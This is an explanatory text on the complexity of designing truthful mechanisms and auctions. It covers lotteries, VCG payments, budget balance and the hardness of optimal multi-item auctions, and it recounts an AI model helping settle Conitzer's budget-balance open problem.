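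Averaging also explains why, in Jameson and colleagues' tests with two reviewers, requiring the mechanism to treat both reviewers alike did not lower the best achievable value. The reviewers had the same possible types and utilities, so an organiser could take a mechanism that treats them differently and swap their roles with probability one half. The resulting mechanism treats them alike, is still truthful and achieves the same value on average.

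The games from the two hardness proofs show what changes when probabilities can be fractions. Without chance, two linked points in the three-point network could not both have high outcomes, because the agent who got 1 instead of 45 would lie to get 2. If a fair coin decides who gets the 45, each agent expects 23 and has no reason to lie for 2. The organiser can then put a high outcome at all three points, for a total of 204 instead of 202. No cell could be worth more, so this is the best mechanism. The same method works for every network, and the organiser never has to look for an independent set.

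In the knapsack game, a lottery lets the organiser pack part of an item. Suppose the bag holds a weight of 4 instead of 5. The best choice of whole items is then item 3 alone, with a value of 5. But the organiser could pack item 1 for certain and item 2 with probability 2/3, for an average weight of 2 + 2 = 4 and an average value of 3 + 8/3, or about 5.67. Packing with fractions is easy because the organiser can add items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, and split the last one to fill the bag.

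### An example where a lottery raises welfare

Conitzer and Sandholm give a small example with three outcomes, here called A, B and C. Agent 1 is equally likely to be of a mild or a strong type, and agent 2 has only one type. Their utilities are:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1, mild** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1, strong** | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Only agent 1 has anything to report, so the two standards of truthfulness coincide. An organiser who knew agent 1's type would choose C for the mild type (total utility 4) and A for the strong type (total utility 8), for an average of 6. But a mild agent gets 0 from C and 1 from A, so it would claim to be strong.

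Four of the nine deterministic mechanisms are truthful. Always choosing A gives an expected welfare of 4.5, always choosing B gives 2, and always choosing C gives 4. The fourth is the best. It chooses B for the mild type and A for the strong type, which gives (2 + 8)/2 = 5.

Now let the organiser keep A for the strong type and give the mild type a lottery, with B at probability p and C otherwise. A mild agent expects 2p from the truth and 1 from claiming to be strong. It tells the truth if

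2p ≥ 1.

Expected welfare is [2p + 4(1 − p) + 8]/2 = 6 − p, so the organiser wants p as small as possible. The mild type's truthfulness condition requires p to be at least 1/2. At p = 1/2, a mild agent gets exactly 1 whether it lies or tells the truth, and expected welfare is 5.5. The strong type's condition doesn't bind, because a strong agent gets 8 by telling the truth and only 1 by lying.

The organiser could relax the binding condition by making the lie less attractive, but this would lower expected welfare. For example, it could choose A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1 when agent 1 claims to be strong. Claiming to be strong would then be worth only 0.9 to a mild agent, so p could fall to 0.45. Welfare would rise from 3 to 3.1 when agent 1 is mild but fall from 8 to 7.6 when it is strong, so the average would fall from 5.5 to 5.35. Other small changes also lower welfare.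 In this problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so no lottery can achieve more than 5.5.

The half-half lottery is an even mixture of two deterministic mechanisms. The first chooses B for the mild type, has a welfare of 5, and makes telling the truth better than lying by 1. The second chooses C for the mild type, has a welfare of 6, and makes lying better than telling the truth by 1. In the mixture, these differences cancel, so lying is no better than telling the truth. Mixing only truthful deterministic mechanisms could never beat the best of them. The lottery does better because it includes a mechanism that is not truthful by itself.

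A lottery also helps the arbitrator of the divorcing couple. Conitzer's *Automated Mechanism Design* uses a solver to find a randomized mechanism under the Bayes-Nash standard. If only one spouse reports "high", that spouse gets the painting. If both report "low", the husband gets it with probability 0.57 and the wife with probability 0.43. If both report "high", the painting is burned with probability 0.45 and otherwise goes to the husband. That risk is enough to keep both spouses honest. Expected welfare is about 35.1, compared with 32.48 for the best deterministic mechanism.

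Chance does not always help. Jameson and colleagues computed mechanisms that maximise total utility with three reviewers, and all of them were deterministic, even though the programme allowed lotteries.

### An argument from complexity

Conitzer and Sandholm also argue indirectly that, if P ≠ NP, the best randomised mechanism must in some settings achieve strictly higher welfare than the best deterministic one. If the two were always equally good, one could determine whether a deterministic mechanism can reach a goal G by solving the linear programme and comparing its optimum with G. This would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

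This argument rests on an unproved assumption and does not identify any such setting. The example with A, B and C needs no assumption, because anyone can check all nine deterministic mechanisms by hand and see that the best achieves 5, less than the lottery's 5.5. The complexity argument also implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can calculate for every setting how much a lottery would add, because subtracting that amount from the optimum of the linear programme would give the value of the best deterministic mechanism, which is hard to find.

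### Where the result stops

The theorems hold for any constant number of agents, but the programme, like the mechanism's table, grows exponentially with that number. In Conitzer's tests with four types and four outcomes, increasing the number of agents from four to five raised the average solving time under dominant strategies from 1.32 to 48.19 seconds. Under the Bayes-Nash standard, the programme for eight agents took up more than 400 megabytes, and the test stopped there.

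The input must also list every outcome, unless the decision consists of separate issues and each agent's utility is a sum over them. Thirty yes-or-no issues have more than a billion combined outcomes, but in this case expected utility depends only on the probability of "yes" on each issue, so thirty unknowns per cell are enough. Sandholm's overview, *Automated Mechanism Design*, reports that the randomised problem can then still be solved in polynomial time, while the deterministic one is NP-complete. Many auctions do not have this structure, and for some of them the design problem is hard even with lotteries.

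The overview adds that the objective must be linear in the probabilities, as expected welfare is. Some reasonable wishes don't meet this condition. For instance, an organiser might want to use only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 because people understand them easily. The organiser would then again be choosing among isolated points, and Jameson and colleagues saw no straightforward way to build this restriction into the programme.

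A more delicate assumption is that agents judge a lottery by its expected utility. In the example, a mild agent is assumed to be indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 0 and a certain 1. If the organiser has overestimated B and it is really worth 1.8, the lottery is worth 0.9 and the agent lies. The deterministic mechanism that gives the mild type B still works despite this mistake, because the agent still prefers B to A. Under dominant strategies, a deterministic mechanism depends only on how each type ranks the outcomes, while a lottery also depends on how strongly each type prefers one outcome to another. The organiser can make the lottery somewhat safer by raising p to 0.6, which lowers welfare from 5.5 to 5.4.

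The agent must also be unable to predict the draw. A mild agent who knew that the coin would select C would claim to be strong. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, calls a mechanism strongly truthful if agents have no reason to lie even when they know the random bits. For an organiser who maximises an expected objective, this stricter demand removes the whole benefit of chance. Once the bits are known, what remains is a truthful deterministic mechanism, so the expected objective is an average over such mechanisms and cannot exceed the best of them. Finding the best achievable value is then as hard as before. (Chance can still help an organiser who cares about the worst case. When two agents divide a list of tasks, a truthful deterministic mechanism may take twice as long as the ideal division. Walsh describes a strongly truthful randomised one that takes at most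 7/4 as long on average.)

### Objections to using lotteries

Even an organiser who trusts these assumptions may not be free to use a lottery. In 2012, German authorities opened criminal investigations into transplant centres where doctors had exaggerated their patients' illnesses to get them organs sooner. Donations fell by around 30 percent the following year. When Walsh was asked to help update a multinational scheme for matching organs to patients, it was explicitly required to be deterministic so that auditors could check it.

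Walsh gives several reasons to require that a mechanism not use chance. True randomness is difficult to obtain and usually has to come from an outside source. The organiser can hardly show that a single draw was fair, and even with repeated draws, an auditor may need a great many to be confident. A voter who hears that a random draw gave someone else the decision has little choice but to trust the person who ran it.

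Sandholm answers a related complaint, that computed mechanisms are complicated and unfamiliar, by arguing that agents need to understand only that taking part and telling the truth is best for them. This is a fair answer, but it does not help an agent who doubts that the draw was honest.

Walsh's own solution is to let the agents supply the randomness. In the example with A, B and C, agent 1 could report its type and both agents could submit a 0 or a 1. If agent 1 reports that it is mild, the organiser chooses B when the two numbers match and C when they differ. A mild agent 1 wants B and agent 2 wants C, so each does best to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium both pick their numbers at random. B and C then each come up half the time, and welfare is 5.5. The rule is a fixed table that anyone can audit. It beats the deterministic limit of 5 because that limit applies only when agents report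 just their types and do not randomise.

Using chance weakens the guarantee of honesty. If agent 2 could find out agent 1's number in advance, agent 2 could always get C. If agent 1 were mild and feared this, it would claim to be strong.

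## Does it help if the organiser can use payments or seeks its own profit?

Payments can also make honesty worthwhile, without requiring lotteries. An organiser can charge an agent for an outcome that hurts the others, or compensate it for one it dislikes. An agent's utility is again its value for the outcome minus its payment. If money may enter or leave the group of agents, an organiser who wants the highest social welfare can easily find the best deterministic mechanism. The problem becomes NP-hard again if the money has to stay within the group, or if the organiser wants something else, such as profit.

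### A single agent with something to report

Several of these results concern settings where only one agent has private information and everyone knows the preferences of any other agents. The two standards of truthfulness then coincide, so a hardness proof for one reporting agent applies to both. It also applies to any larger number of agents, since the extra ones might have nothing to report.

The earlier example with outcomes A, B and C has this form. Without payments, the best deterministic mechanism achieves a welfare of 5 instead of the ideal 6, because agent 1, when mild, would claim to be strong to get A instead of C.

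Now suppose agent 1 must pay agent 2 an amount of 4 whenever the outcome is A or B. That is exactly what agent 2 loses by not getting C. Agent 1's payoffs become:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Mild** | 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| **Strong** | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |

The mild type now prefers C and the strong type prefers A, so agent 1 tells the truth and welfare is 6. Agent 2 ends up with 4 in either case.

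Conitzer and Sandholm's 2003 paper on the single-agent setting, also called *Automated Mechanism Design*, shows that with one reporting agent and payments, it is easy to construct a deterministic mechanism that maximises welfare. The mechanism picks the best outcome for every type, not just the best on average. The same problem is NP-complete without payments.

The paper also shows that, even with payments and only one reporting agent, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete if the organiser may have any objective. Suppose the organiser wants A for the mild type and C for the strong type. Let p be the extra amount that agent 1 pays for A. The mild type will choose A only if p is at most 1, and the strong type will choose C only if p is at least 8, so no price produces both outcomes.

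With one reporting agent, suitable payments exist exactly when no reshuffling of the chosen outcomes among the agent's types would raise its total value, summed over those types. Here a swap would raise that total from 1 to 8. Outcomes that maximise welfare always meet this condition. A reshuffle leaves the other agents' total unchanged, so if it raised the reporting agent's total, it would also raise welfare, which the original outcomes had already maximised. With another objective, there may be no payments that support both the organiser's favourite outcome for one type and its favourite for another, so the organiser has to search for the best combination that payments can support.

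### An organiser who wants to be paid

Profit is the most common objective other than welfare. In 2004, Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*, studied an organiser who maximises the expected value of

g(o) + Σᵢ πᵢ,

where g(o) is the organiser's own liking for outcome o and πᵢ is the payment from agent i. A pure profit-seeker has g = 0 everywhere. If payments are impossible, only g remains.

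This organiser would demand infinite payments if the agents could not refuse to take part. The mechanism must therefore be individually rational, which means that no agent is worse off for taking part. The ex post version requires this to hold even when an agent knows everybody's type. The weaker ex interim version requires only that an agent who knows just its own type expects to be no worse off. With a single agent, the two versions are the same.

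A profit-seeker still has to consider the agents' preferences, because they limit what it can charge. It can't just choose the outcome with the highest welfare and charge each agent its full reported value, because agents would then understate their values. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value an item at 2 or at 10. A price of 2 brings in 2, while a price of 10 brings in 5 on average. The seller does better to ask for 10 and leave the item unsold half the time, even if it has no use for the item itself.

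That problem is easy because the seller can try each possible value as the price. With many products, a cheap one can draw buyers away from an expensive one. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that maximising payments with a deterministic mechanism is NP-complete, even with one agent whose types are all equally likely. Their proof translates MINSAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies *at most* K clauses of a logical formula, into this payment problem.

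For example, the three clauses "x or y", "x" and "not-x or y", with K = 1, correspond to a game in which a shop has one customer. The customer has five equally likely types, one for each variable and one for each clause. The shop stocks four products called "x true", "x false", "y true" and "y false", and one special product for each clause.

| Customer's type | Products it wants | Value of each |
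| --- | --- | --- |
| variable x | "x true", "x false" | 5 |
| variable y | "y true", "y false" | 5 |
| clause "x or y" | "x true", "y true", its special product | 6 |
| clause "x" | "x true", its special product | 6 |
| clause "not-x or y" | "x false", "y true", its special product | 6 |

The customer values every other product at 0 and buys at most one.

To earn anything from the variable types, the shop must sell each of them one of its two products, for at most 5. These two choices amount to an assignment of true and false. A clause type would pay 6 for its special product, unless one of the products sold at 5 is also worth 6 to it. In that case, it would claim to be the variable type and keep a surplus of 1, so the shop can charge it only 5. This happens exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause. The shop therefore earns 5 from every type, plus 1 for each clause that the assignment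 does not satisfy:

| x | y | Clauses satisfied | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | 3 | 5.0 |
| true | false | 2 | 5.2 |
| false | true | 2 | 5.2 |
| false | false | 1 | 5.4 |

The goal in the general construction is |Θ| + (|C| − K)/|Θ|, where |Θ| is the number of types and |C| the number of clauses. Here that is 5 + 2/5 = 5.4, and only the last assignment reaches it. The shop can't do better by refusing to serve a variable type, because the other four types pay at most 6 each, or 24 in total, which is less than the 25 it earns even from the worst assignment. Finding the most profitable prices therefore solves the MINSAT problem.

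Lotteries make the problem easy again. The shop can offer the x type a ticket that gives "x true" or "x false" with equal probability, and offer the y type a similar ticket for the y products. Each ticket is worth 5 to the type it was made for, but only 3 to a clause type that wants one of the two products. No clause type will pay 5 for a ticket, so all three pay 6 for their special products. Average revenue rises to 28/5 = 5.6, the most these customers would ever pay.

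Conitzer and Sandholm show that a linear programme finds the best randomised mechanism for any fixed number of agents, under either standard of truthfulness and either version of individual rationality. This holds even if the agents' types are correlated. Payments add more unknowns to the programme. With two agents, ten types each and four outcomes, there are 200 payments as well as 400 probabilities.

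Deterministic design is also NP-complete for an organiser who cannot collect payments and cares only about the outcome. The proof again uses MINSAT, but in place of a higher price, the organiser has a favourite outcome that gives every clause type a utility of 1. If some variable type gets an outcome that a clause type values at 2, the clause type will lie to get that outcome instead. Otherwise, it accepts the organiser's favourite. The organiser can therefore choose its favourite only for clauses that the assignment does not satisfy. The proof needs individual rationality, because without it the organiser would choose its favourite outcome for every type.

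### Bidders who only use their best item

The shop is also an example of a combinatorial auction with a single bidder. Conitzer and Sandholm call a bidder's preferences "best-only" if a bundle is worth only as much as its best item. Someone who needs a hotel room for one night has such preferences, since a second room adds nothing. Which room is best can depend on the bidder's type.

A seller never gains by giving more than one item to a bidder who values a bundle only for its best item. If the seller hands over just that item, an honest bidder loses nothing, and anyone who would lie to get the bundle has less reason to do so. Each item then corresponds to one outcome, so the hardness result carries over, and designing the deterministic auction with the highest revenue is NP-complete even for a single bidder with equally likely types.

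The randomised problem is also small, for the same reason. With k bidders and |S| items, each bidder gets one item or none, so there are fewer than (|S| + 1)ᵏ possible allocations. For two bidders and 30 items, that is fewer than 961, although the items form more than a billion bundles. The seller can list every allocation and solve a linear programme. In 2004, Conitzer and Sandholm described this method as one of the few known polynomial-time ways to design an optimal combinatorial auction. The method depends on the bidders having no use for a second item.

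### Why Vickrey-Clarke-Groves makes welfare easy

In the example with A, B and C, agent 1 paid for the loss that it caused agent 2. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) does the same with any number of reporting agents. Let vⱼ(x) be the value that agent j reports for outcome x. The organiser chooses the outcome x* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

tᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*).

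The first term is the most that the other agents could get if the organiser ignored agent i. The second is what they actually get. If agent i reports truthfully, its value minus its payment is

Σⱼ vⱼ(x*) − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x).

Agent i cannot affect the last term, so it wants the outcome that maximises the total of its own true value and the others' reported values. The organiser chooses this outcome if agent i tells the truth, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

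The organiser can now choose the outcome for each cell of the table separately, because the payments remove any temptation to lie, whatever the other cells contain. With two agents, ten types per agent and four outcomes, it only has to compare four totals in each of 100 cells.

For the divorcing couple, VCG works as follows if ties go to the wife:

| Husband reports | Wife reports | Who gets the painting | Payment |
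| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | wife | wife pays 2 |
| high | low | husband | husband pays 2 |
| low | high | wife | wife pays 2 |
| high | high | wife | wife pays 100 |

Expected welfare is 37.28, as high as if the arbitrator knew both types. But the couple pays the arbitrator or some other outsider 2 with probability 0.96 and 100 with probability 0.04, which is 5.92 on average. This leaves the couple with 31.36, less than the 32.48 they would get from the Bayes-Nash mechanism without payments, even though that mechanism sometimes burns the painting.

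VCG is truthful because agents cannot profit from each other's payments. Giving the money back in equal shares lets them do so, and the mechanism is then no longer truthful, as students have to show in *assignment 10* from the University of British Columbia (UBC). In the couple's case, suppose the husband cares little for the painting and the wife reports "high". If he tells the truth, she pays 2 and he gets 1 of it. If he also reports "high", she still gets the painting but pays 100, and he gets 50.

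### When the money has to stay with the agents

Strong budget balance requires the payments to and from the agents to add up to zero. A couple and their arbitrator may want this so that the arbitrator neither profits nor subsidises them. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that a truthful mechanism cannot in general combine strong budget balance with the highest possible welfare. *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2018) shows that if a deterministic mechanism is strongly budget-balanced and truthful in dominant strategies, it must have a "sink", an agent whose valuation it ignores and who receives the leftover money. In the example with A, B and C, agent 2 could be the sink without reducing welfare because it had nothing to report, but ignoring an agent usually reduces welfare.

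These theorems assume that the agents might have any of a wide range of valuations. A particular setting may have a way out, and the couple's does. Suppose that a spouse who is the only one to report "high" gets the painting and pays the other 10, and that otherwise the two own it jointly. The payoffs, with payments included, are:

| True type | Other spouse reports | Payoff from the truth | Payoff from lying |
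| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | 1 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| low | high | 10 | 1 |
| high | low | 100 − 10 = 90 | 50 |
| high | high | 50 | 10 |

Truth-telling is dominant, no money leaves the couple, and welfare is 37.28.

Suppose an owner values an item at 1 or 5 and a buyer values it at 3 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the owner's value is 5 and the buyer's is 3. Suppose also that a deterministic mechanism trades in all three worthwhile cases, neither side ever trades at a loss, and truth-telling is dominant. When the values are 1 and 7, the buyer can pay at most 3, because it could claim a value of 3 and would then pay no more than that. The owner must receive at least 5, because it could claim a value of 5 and would then receive at least that much. An outsider must therefore contribute at least 2.

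With strong budget balance, the mechanism must give up at least one of the trades. A fixed price of 3 is as good as any deterministic mechanism. It loses the trade between an owner who values the item at 5 and a buyer who values it at 7, so the average gain from trade is 2 instead of the ideal 2.5. As in the proof with the independent-set problem, a good choice in one cell can rule out a good choice in another, so the organiser can no longer fill in the table cell by cell.

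A lottery recovers part of the loss. When the owner's value is 1 and the buyer's is 7, they always trade, at a price of 4. When the values are 1 and 3, they trade with probability 3/4 at a price of 3, and when they are 5 and 7, with probability 3/4 at a price of 5. Facing an owner with value 1, a buyer with value 7 gains 7 − 4 = 3 by telling the truth and an expected 3/4 × (7 − 3) = 3 by claiming a value of 3, so the buyer has no reason to lie. The same holds for the owner. The average gain from trade is 2.25.

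### Conitzer's open problem

For a long time, nobody knew whether budget balance makes the general design problem hard. In 2015, during a programme at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, Conitzer asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the deterministic, strongly budget-balanced mechanism with the highest welfare. The main version of the question requires truth-telling to be a dominant strategy and participation to be individually rational ex post.

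Conitzer writes the problem as a mixed integer programme, with an unknown that must be 0 or 1 for each combination of reports and outcome, and payments that may be any numbers. If the organiser has decided on the outcomes, only the payments remain, and a linear programme can find suitable ones or show that none exist. If lotteries are allowed, the whole problem is a linear programme, because budget balance only adds the condition that certain payments sum to zero. The open question was therefore how hard it is to choose outcomes without lotteries.

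Conitzer published the problem in June 2026, after the organisers of Google Research's workshop *AI-Driven Research in Econ-CS* (2026) asked researchers for open problems on which to test AI systems. He first tried it on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. As he recounts in *More on AI and math*, the model could not download his description, so it guessed at the problem and spent a long time on a different one, which had already been solved in one of his early papers. The model did not detect this, nor did it solve that problem. Once it had the right problem, it made some progress, mainly by finding integrality gaps, which are cases where fractional choices achieve more than whole ones, like the difference between 2.25 and 2 in the sale above. Conitzer judged this to be about what a very competent doctoral student might achieve in a week, but it did not settle the question.

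His colleague Ryan O'Donnell, a theoretical computer scientist who works in other areas, then gave the problem to the same model. He suggested it first try to prove NP-hardness, because he thought it would probably be better at such proofs. The model proved it on the first attempt, after nearly an hour. This answers Conitzer's question, since an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

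The model's proof is more than seven pages long, and Conitzer had trouble finding the intuition behind it. He and O'Donnell had the model look for mistakes, partly by checking many examples, and it found none. Conitzer then decided that proving the result himself would be easier than understanding the existing proof. Knowing which answer to aim for helped him, and he reports in *Even more on AI and math* that his own proof takes two pages and establishes a slightly stronger result.

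Conitzer's original list included several variants, and he does not report a solution to them:

- **Ex interim individual rationality.** Agents decide whether to take part knowing only their own type. This allows a mechanism to leave an agent worse off in some cases if it makes up for this in others.
- **Bayes-Nash equilibrium.** For agents with independent types, the dAGVA mechanism already combines the highest welfare with strong budget balance under this standard. But it may leave some agents worse off than if they had stayed away, so the question is open when participation is voluntary.
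- **Weak budget balance.** The agents may pay in more than they receive, and the difference is burned. The organiser must weigh the better outcomes that this makes possible against the money lost.

Burning money can make many more trades possible. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a sale by one owner to one buyer in settings where every truthful, strongly budget-balanced mechanism amounts to a posted price, which may be drawn at random. If the price scale has n separate gaps, each with an owner's value at the bottom and a buyer's value at the top, a posted price can fall into only one of them, so the probabilities of trade for these n pairs add up to at most 1. The paper constructs truthful mechanisms with burned money that raise this sum to at least n/2. In these mechanisms, the probability of trade grows by a fixed factor with each step up in the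 buyer's value or down in the owner's. Because the mechanisms use lotteries, the result does not show how to find the best deterministic mechanism.

The table below lists the variants, assuming that the number of agents is fixed and that the types and outcomes are listed explicitly. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time.

| What the organiser wants | Payments | Best deterministic mechanism | Best randomised mechanism |
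| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social welfare | none | NP-complete, even with one reporting agent | easy |
| Social welfare | allowed, and money may enter or leave the group | easy (VCG) | easy |
| Social welfare, with dominant strategies and ex post individual rationality | must add up to zero | NP-hard | easy |
| Social welfare, in Conitzer's other variants | must add up to zero, or may be burned | open | easy |
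| Any objective | allowed | NP-complete, even with one reporting agent | easy |
| Its own favourite outcomes, with voluntary participation | none | NP-complete, even with one agent | easy |
| The highest payments, with voluntary participation | allowed | NP-complete, even with one agent | easy |
| The highest revenue from best-only bidders | allowed | NP-complete, even with one bidder | easy |

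## How hard is it to design the best auction when there are many items or bidders?

Lotteries made the design problem easy in the earlier settings because the organiser could list every type. A seller with many items often cannot do this. Suppose one buyer is interested in 30 items and is *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. The buyer's value for each item is either low or high, independently of the others. The seller can describe everything it knows with two values and one probability per item, or 90 numbers in total. But the buyer has 2³⁰ possible types, more than a billion. The linear programme for the best auction needs 30 probabilities and a payment for every type, about 33 billion unknowns. It also needs more than a billion billion truthfulness conditions, one for each type and each other type it could claim to be.

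The programme's size is still polynomial in the number of types, but a fast algorithm must now run in time polynomial in the length of those 90 numbers. The problem may still be easy, because a clever method might find the best auction without writing out the programme. Such a method exists for a single item. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that if the bidders' values are independent, the auction with the highest revenue has a simple form, which for one buyer is a set price.

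### Why Myerson's method does not extend to several items

Selling each item separately at its best price can earn less than selling the items as a bundle, or more. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2012) give small examples of both in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*. If two items are each independently worth 1 or 2 to a buyer with equal probability, selling them separately earns at most 2 on average. Selling them together at a price of 3 earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, because only a buyer who values both at 1 refuses. If the items are each worth 0 or 1 instead, selling them separately earns 1 and the bundle earns at most 0.75.

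Sometimes the best auction needs a lottery. Suppose the first item is worth 1 or 2 and the second is worth 1 or 3, again with equal probabilities. The best menu offers both items for 4, and also a ticket for 2.5 that gives the first item for certain and the second with probability 1/2. (A buyer who is indifferent chooses the more expensive offer, which the seller can ensure with a tiny discount.)

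| Values of the two items | Gain from the bundle at 4 | Gain from the ticket at 2.5 | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Average revenue is 10.5/4 = 2.625. This menu can be derived from separate prices of 2 and 3, at which the four types pay 0, 2, 3 and 5, a total of 10. Leaving a surplus of s to the top type, who values the items at 2 and 3, costs the seller s. But the seller can then also sell the first item to the (1, 3) type with probability s, and the second item to the (2, 1) type with probability s/2, without tempting the top type to imitate either of them. These sales bring in s and s/2, so the total rises by s/2.

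At s = 1, the (1, 3) type gets both items for certain. If s rose above 1, this type would want to imitate the top type, so the seller would have to leave the (1, 3) type a surplus as well. Each further unit of s would then cost the seller 2 and bring in only 1, so the seller stops at s = 1.

### Why the best auction is #P-hard to find

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding the auction with the highest revenue is #P-hard, even for one additive buyer whose value for each item is drawn independently from two possibilities. In the auctions they construct, the seller again has to decide how much surplus to leave to the top type, who has the high value for every item.

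An item's gap is the difference between its high and low value. A type that has the low value for some items can imitate the top type but loses the gaps of those items, so it is tempted only once s exceeds their sum. As s rises, more types become tempted, in order of their gap sums, and the seller has to leave each of them a surplus too. The best s is the point where the losses on these types begin to outweigh the gains. In the two-item example, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the (1, 3) type becomes tempted once s exceeds 1, and the seller sets s = 1.

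With many items, finding the stopping point amounts to counting the sets of items whose gap sum is below a given number. For example, the pairs drawn from 3, 5, 6 and 8 have sums of 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, so {3, 6} ranks second. With 60 numbers, there are more than 10¹⁷ sets of 30. Finding a set's rank is #P-hard in general. Daskalakis and colleagues show this by translating the problem of counting the sets whose sum does not exceed a target into the problem of finding a rank.

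They then translate the ranking problem into an auction. They encode the numbers in the gaps and adjust the probability of a high value so that the seller stops exactly at the k-th set. They also add one item with a very small gap. For any given set of the original items, one type has the low value for exactly those items and the extra item. In the best auction, this type gets the extra item for certain if the set is among the first k, and never gets it otherwise. Anyone who can run the best auction for this type can therefore tell whether the set is among the first k, and can find its exact rank by trying different values of k.

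The remaining difficulty is to prove that no other auction does better. Daskalakis and colleagues drop most of the truthfulness conditions, keeping only those between types that differ in a single item. They solve this simpler programme as a minimum-cost flow problem, with flow sent from the top type to the others. They then check that the solution also satisfies the dropped conditions.

### Why the result covers every format of auction

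A seller cannot avoid this difficulty by using several rounds, rising prices or some other format instead of asking for values directly. By the revelation principle, an optimal auction in any format gives each type the same outcome as an optimal truthful mechanism. Each auction problem in the proof has only one optimal truthful mechanism, so a single run of any optimal auction shows whether the chosen type gets the extra item. Anyone who could find and run an optimal auction quickly could therefore solve a #P-hard problem quickly.

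Randomizing does not make designing the best auction easier either, because the theorem already covers sellers who use lotteries. The problem is hard because the best outcome for one type depends on exponentially many others.

The theorem assumes that the buyer, like the seller, has limited computing power. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer whose item values are known but who may have a secret limit on the total value they can enjoy. The seller can simply offer every bundle at its full value, but the buyer then has to find the most valuable bundle within the limit, which is an NP-hard problem. If the buyer had unlimited computing power, the seller could even demand a proof of what the best auction would do and impose a large fine if the proof failed, though Daskalakis and colleagues do not propose this as a practical method.

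### Buyers who want only one item

The best menu can also be too long to write out. *On the Complexity of Optimal Lottery Pricing and Randomized Mechanisms* (Chen, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a best-only buyer whose item values are independent. There are n items worth 1 or 2 each, and one more item worth 0 or n + 2. Each item has its higher value with probability 1/n². For large n, the number of different lotteries in every optimal menu grows in proportion to 2ⁿ.

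Although the menu in this example is long, a fast algorithm can find the right lottery for any buyer. But Chen and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can do this for every such auction, even if each item has only three possible values, unless counting problems can be solved quickly given answers to NP questions. That would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

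If the seller may not use lotteries, it only has to choose one price per item. Finding the best prices is NP-complete with three possible values per item and solvable in polynomial time with two. Banning lotteries seems to make this problem easier, whereas it makes the problem harder when the seller can list the types. The pricing problem is in NP because a list of n prices is short and, since the values are independent, its expected revenue is quick to calculate. Finding the best lottery menu, by contrast, involves counting.

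Even without lotteries, the seller can earn as much from item prices as from any lottery menu if there are only two items with two possible values each, or any number of two-valued items that share the same high value.

Near-optimal prices are easier to find. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) describes a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the best item prices when each item has a finite list of possible values. For lotteries, *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2026) mentions only a slower, quasi-polynomial scheme, whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

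### Deterministic prices for an additive buyer

Chen, Matikas and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* that deterministic pricing for an additive buyer is also #P-hard, even with two possible values per item. The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues does not cover this case, because the best auctions in their proof rely on lotteries.

The best menu in the hard cases is simple, with one price for each item and a discounted price for the full set. One of two known menus must be optimal. The first sells the full set for the sum of the low values, so every buyer accepts and the revenue is obvious. The second prices each item at its high value and the full set at a particular price that is easy to calculate. Determining which menu earns more is #P-hard. No fast test can therefore determine in every case whether selling the items separately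 is the best deterministic method, or whether selling only the full set is.

Chen and colleagues also find two cases where the problem is easy. The first is when the number of items is fixed, because the number of types is then polynomial. The second is when all items, however many there are, have the same two possible values, a and b, with the same probabilities. The best menu then prices each of the n items at the higher value b and the full set at kb + (n − k)a, for some whole number k that is easy to find, and no menu with lotteries earns more. For the two items worth 1 or 2, k is 1 and the full set costs 3.

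### Does it help if all items are alike?

With identical items, the best auction is easy to design when each item has only two possible values, but this result does not extend to more values. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, study additive buyers whose values for all items are drawn independently from one distribution. They require truth-telling to be a dominant strategy and participation to be individually rational ex post.

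When a buyer's value for each item can only be high or low, they give an optimal auction for any number of buyers and items. It ranks each buyer by how many items only that buyer reports as high. Any item reported as high goes to the highest-ranked buyer who reported it as high. The items that everyone reports as low all go to the top-ranked buyer if that buyer's count is large enough, and otherwise stay unsold. This auction is deterministic, and lotteries cannot improve on it.

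With more possible values, the difficulty depends on what can grow:

| Buyers and items | Fixed number of possible values | Any number of possible values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both numbers fixed | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| One buyer, any number of items | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Two items, any number of buyers | polynomial time | #P-hard |

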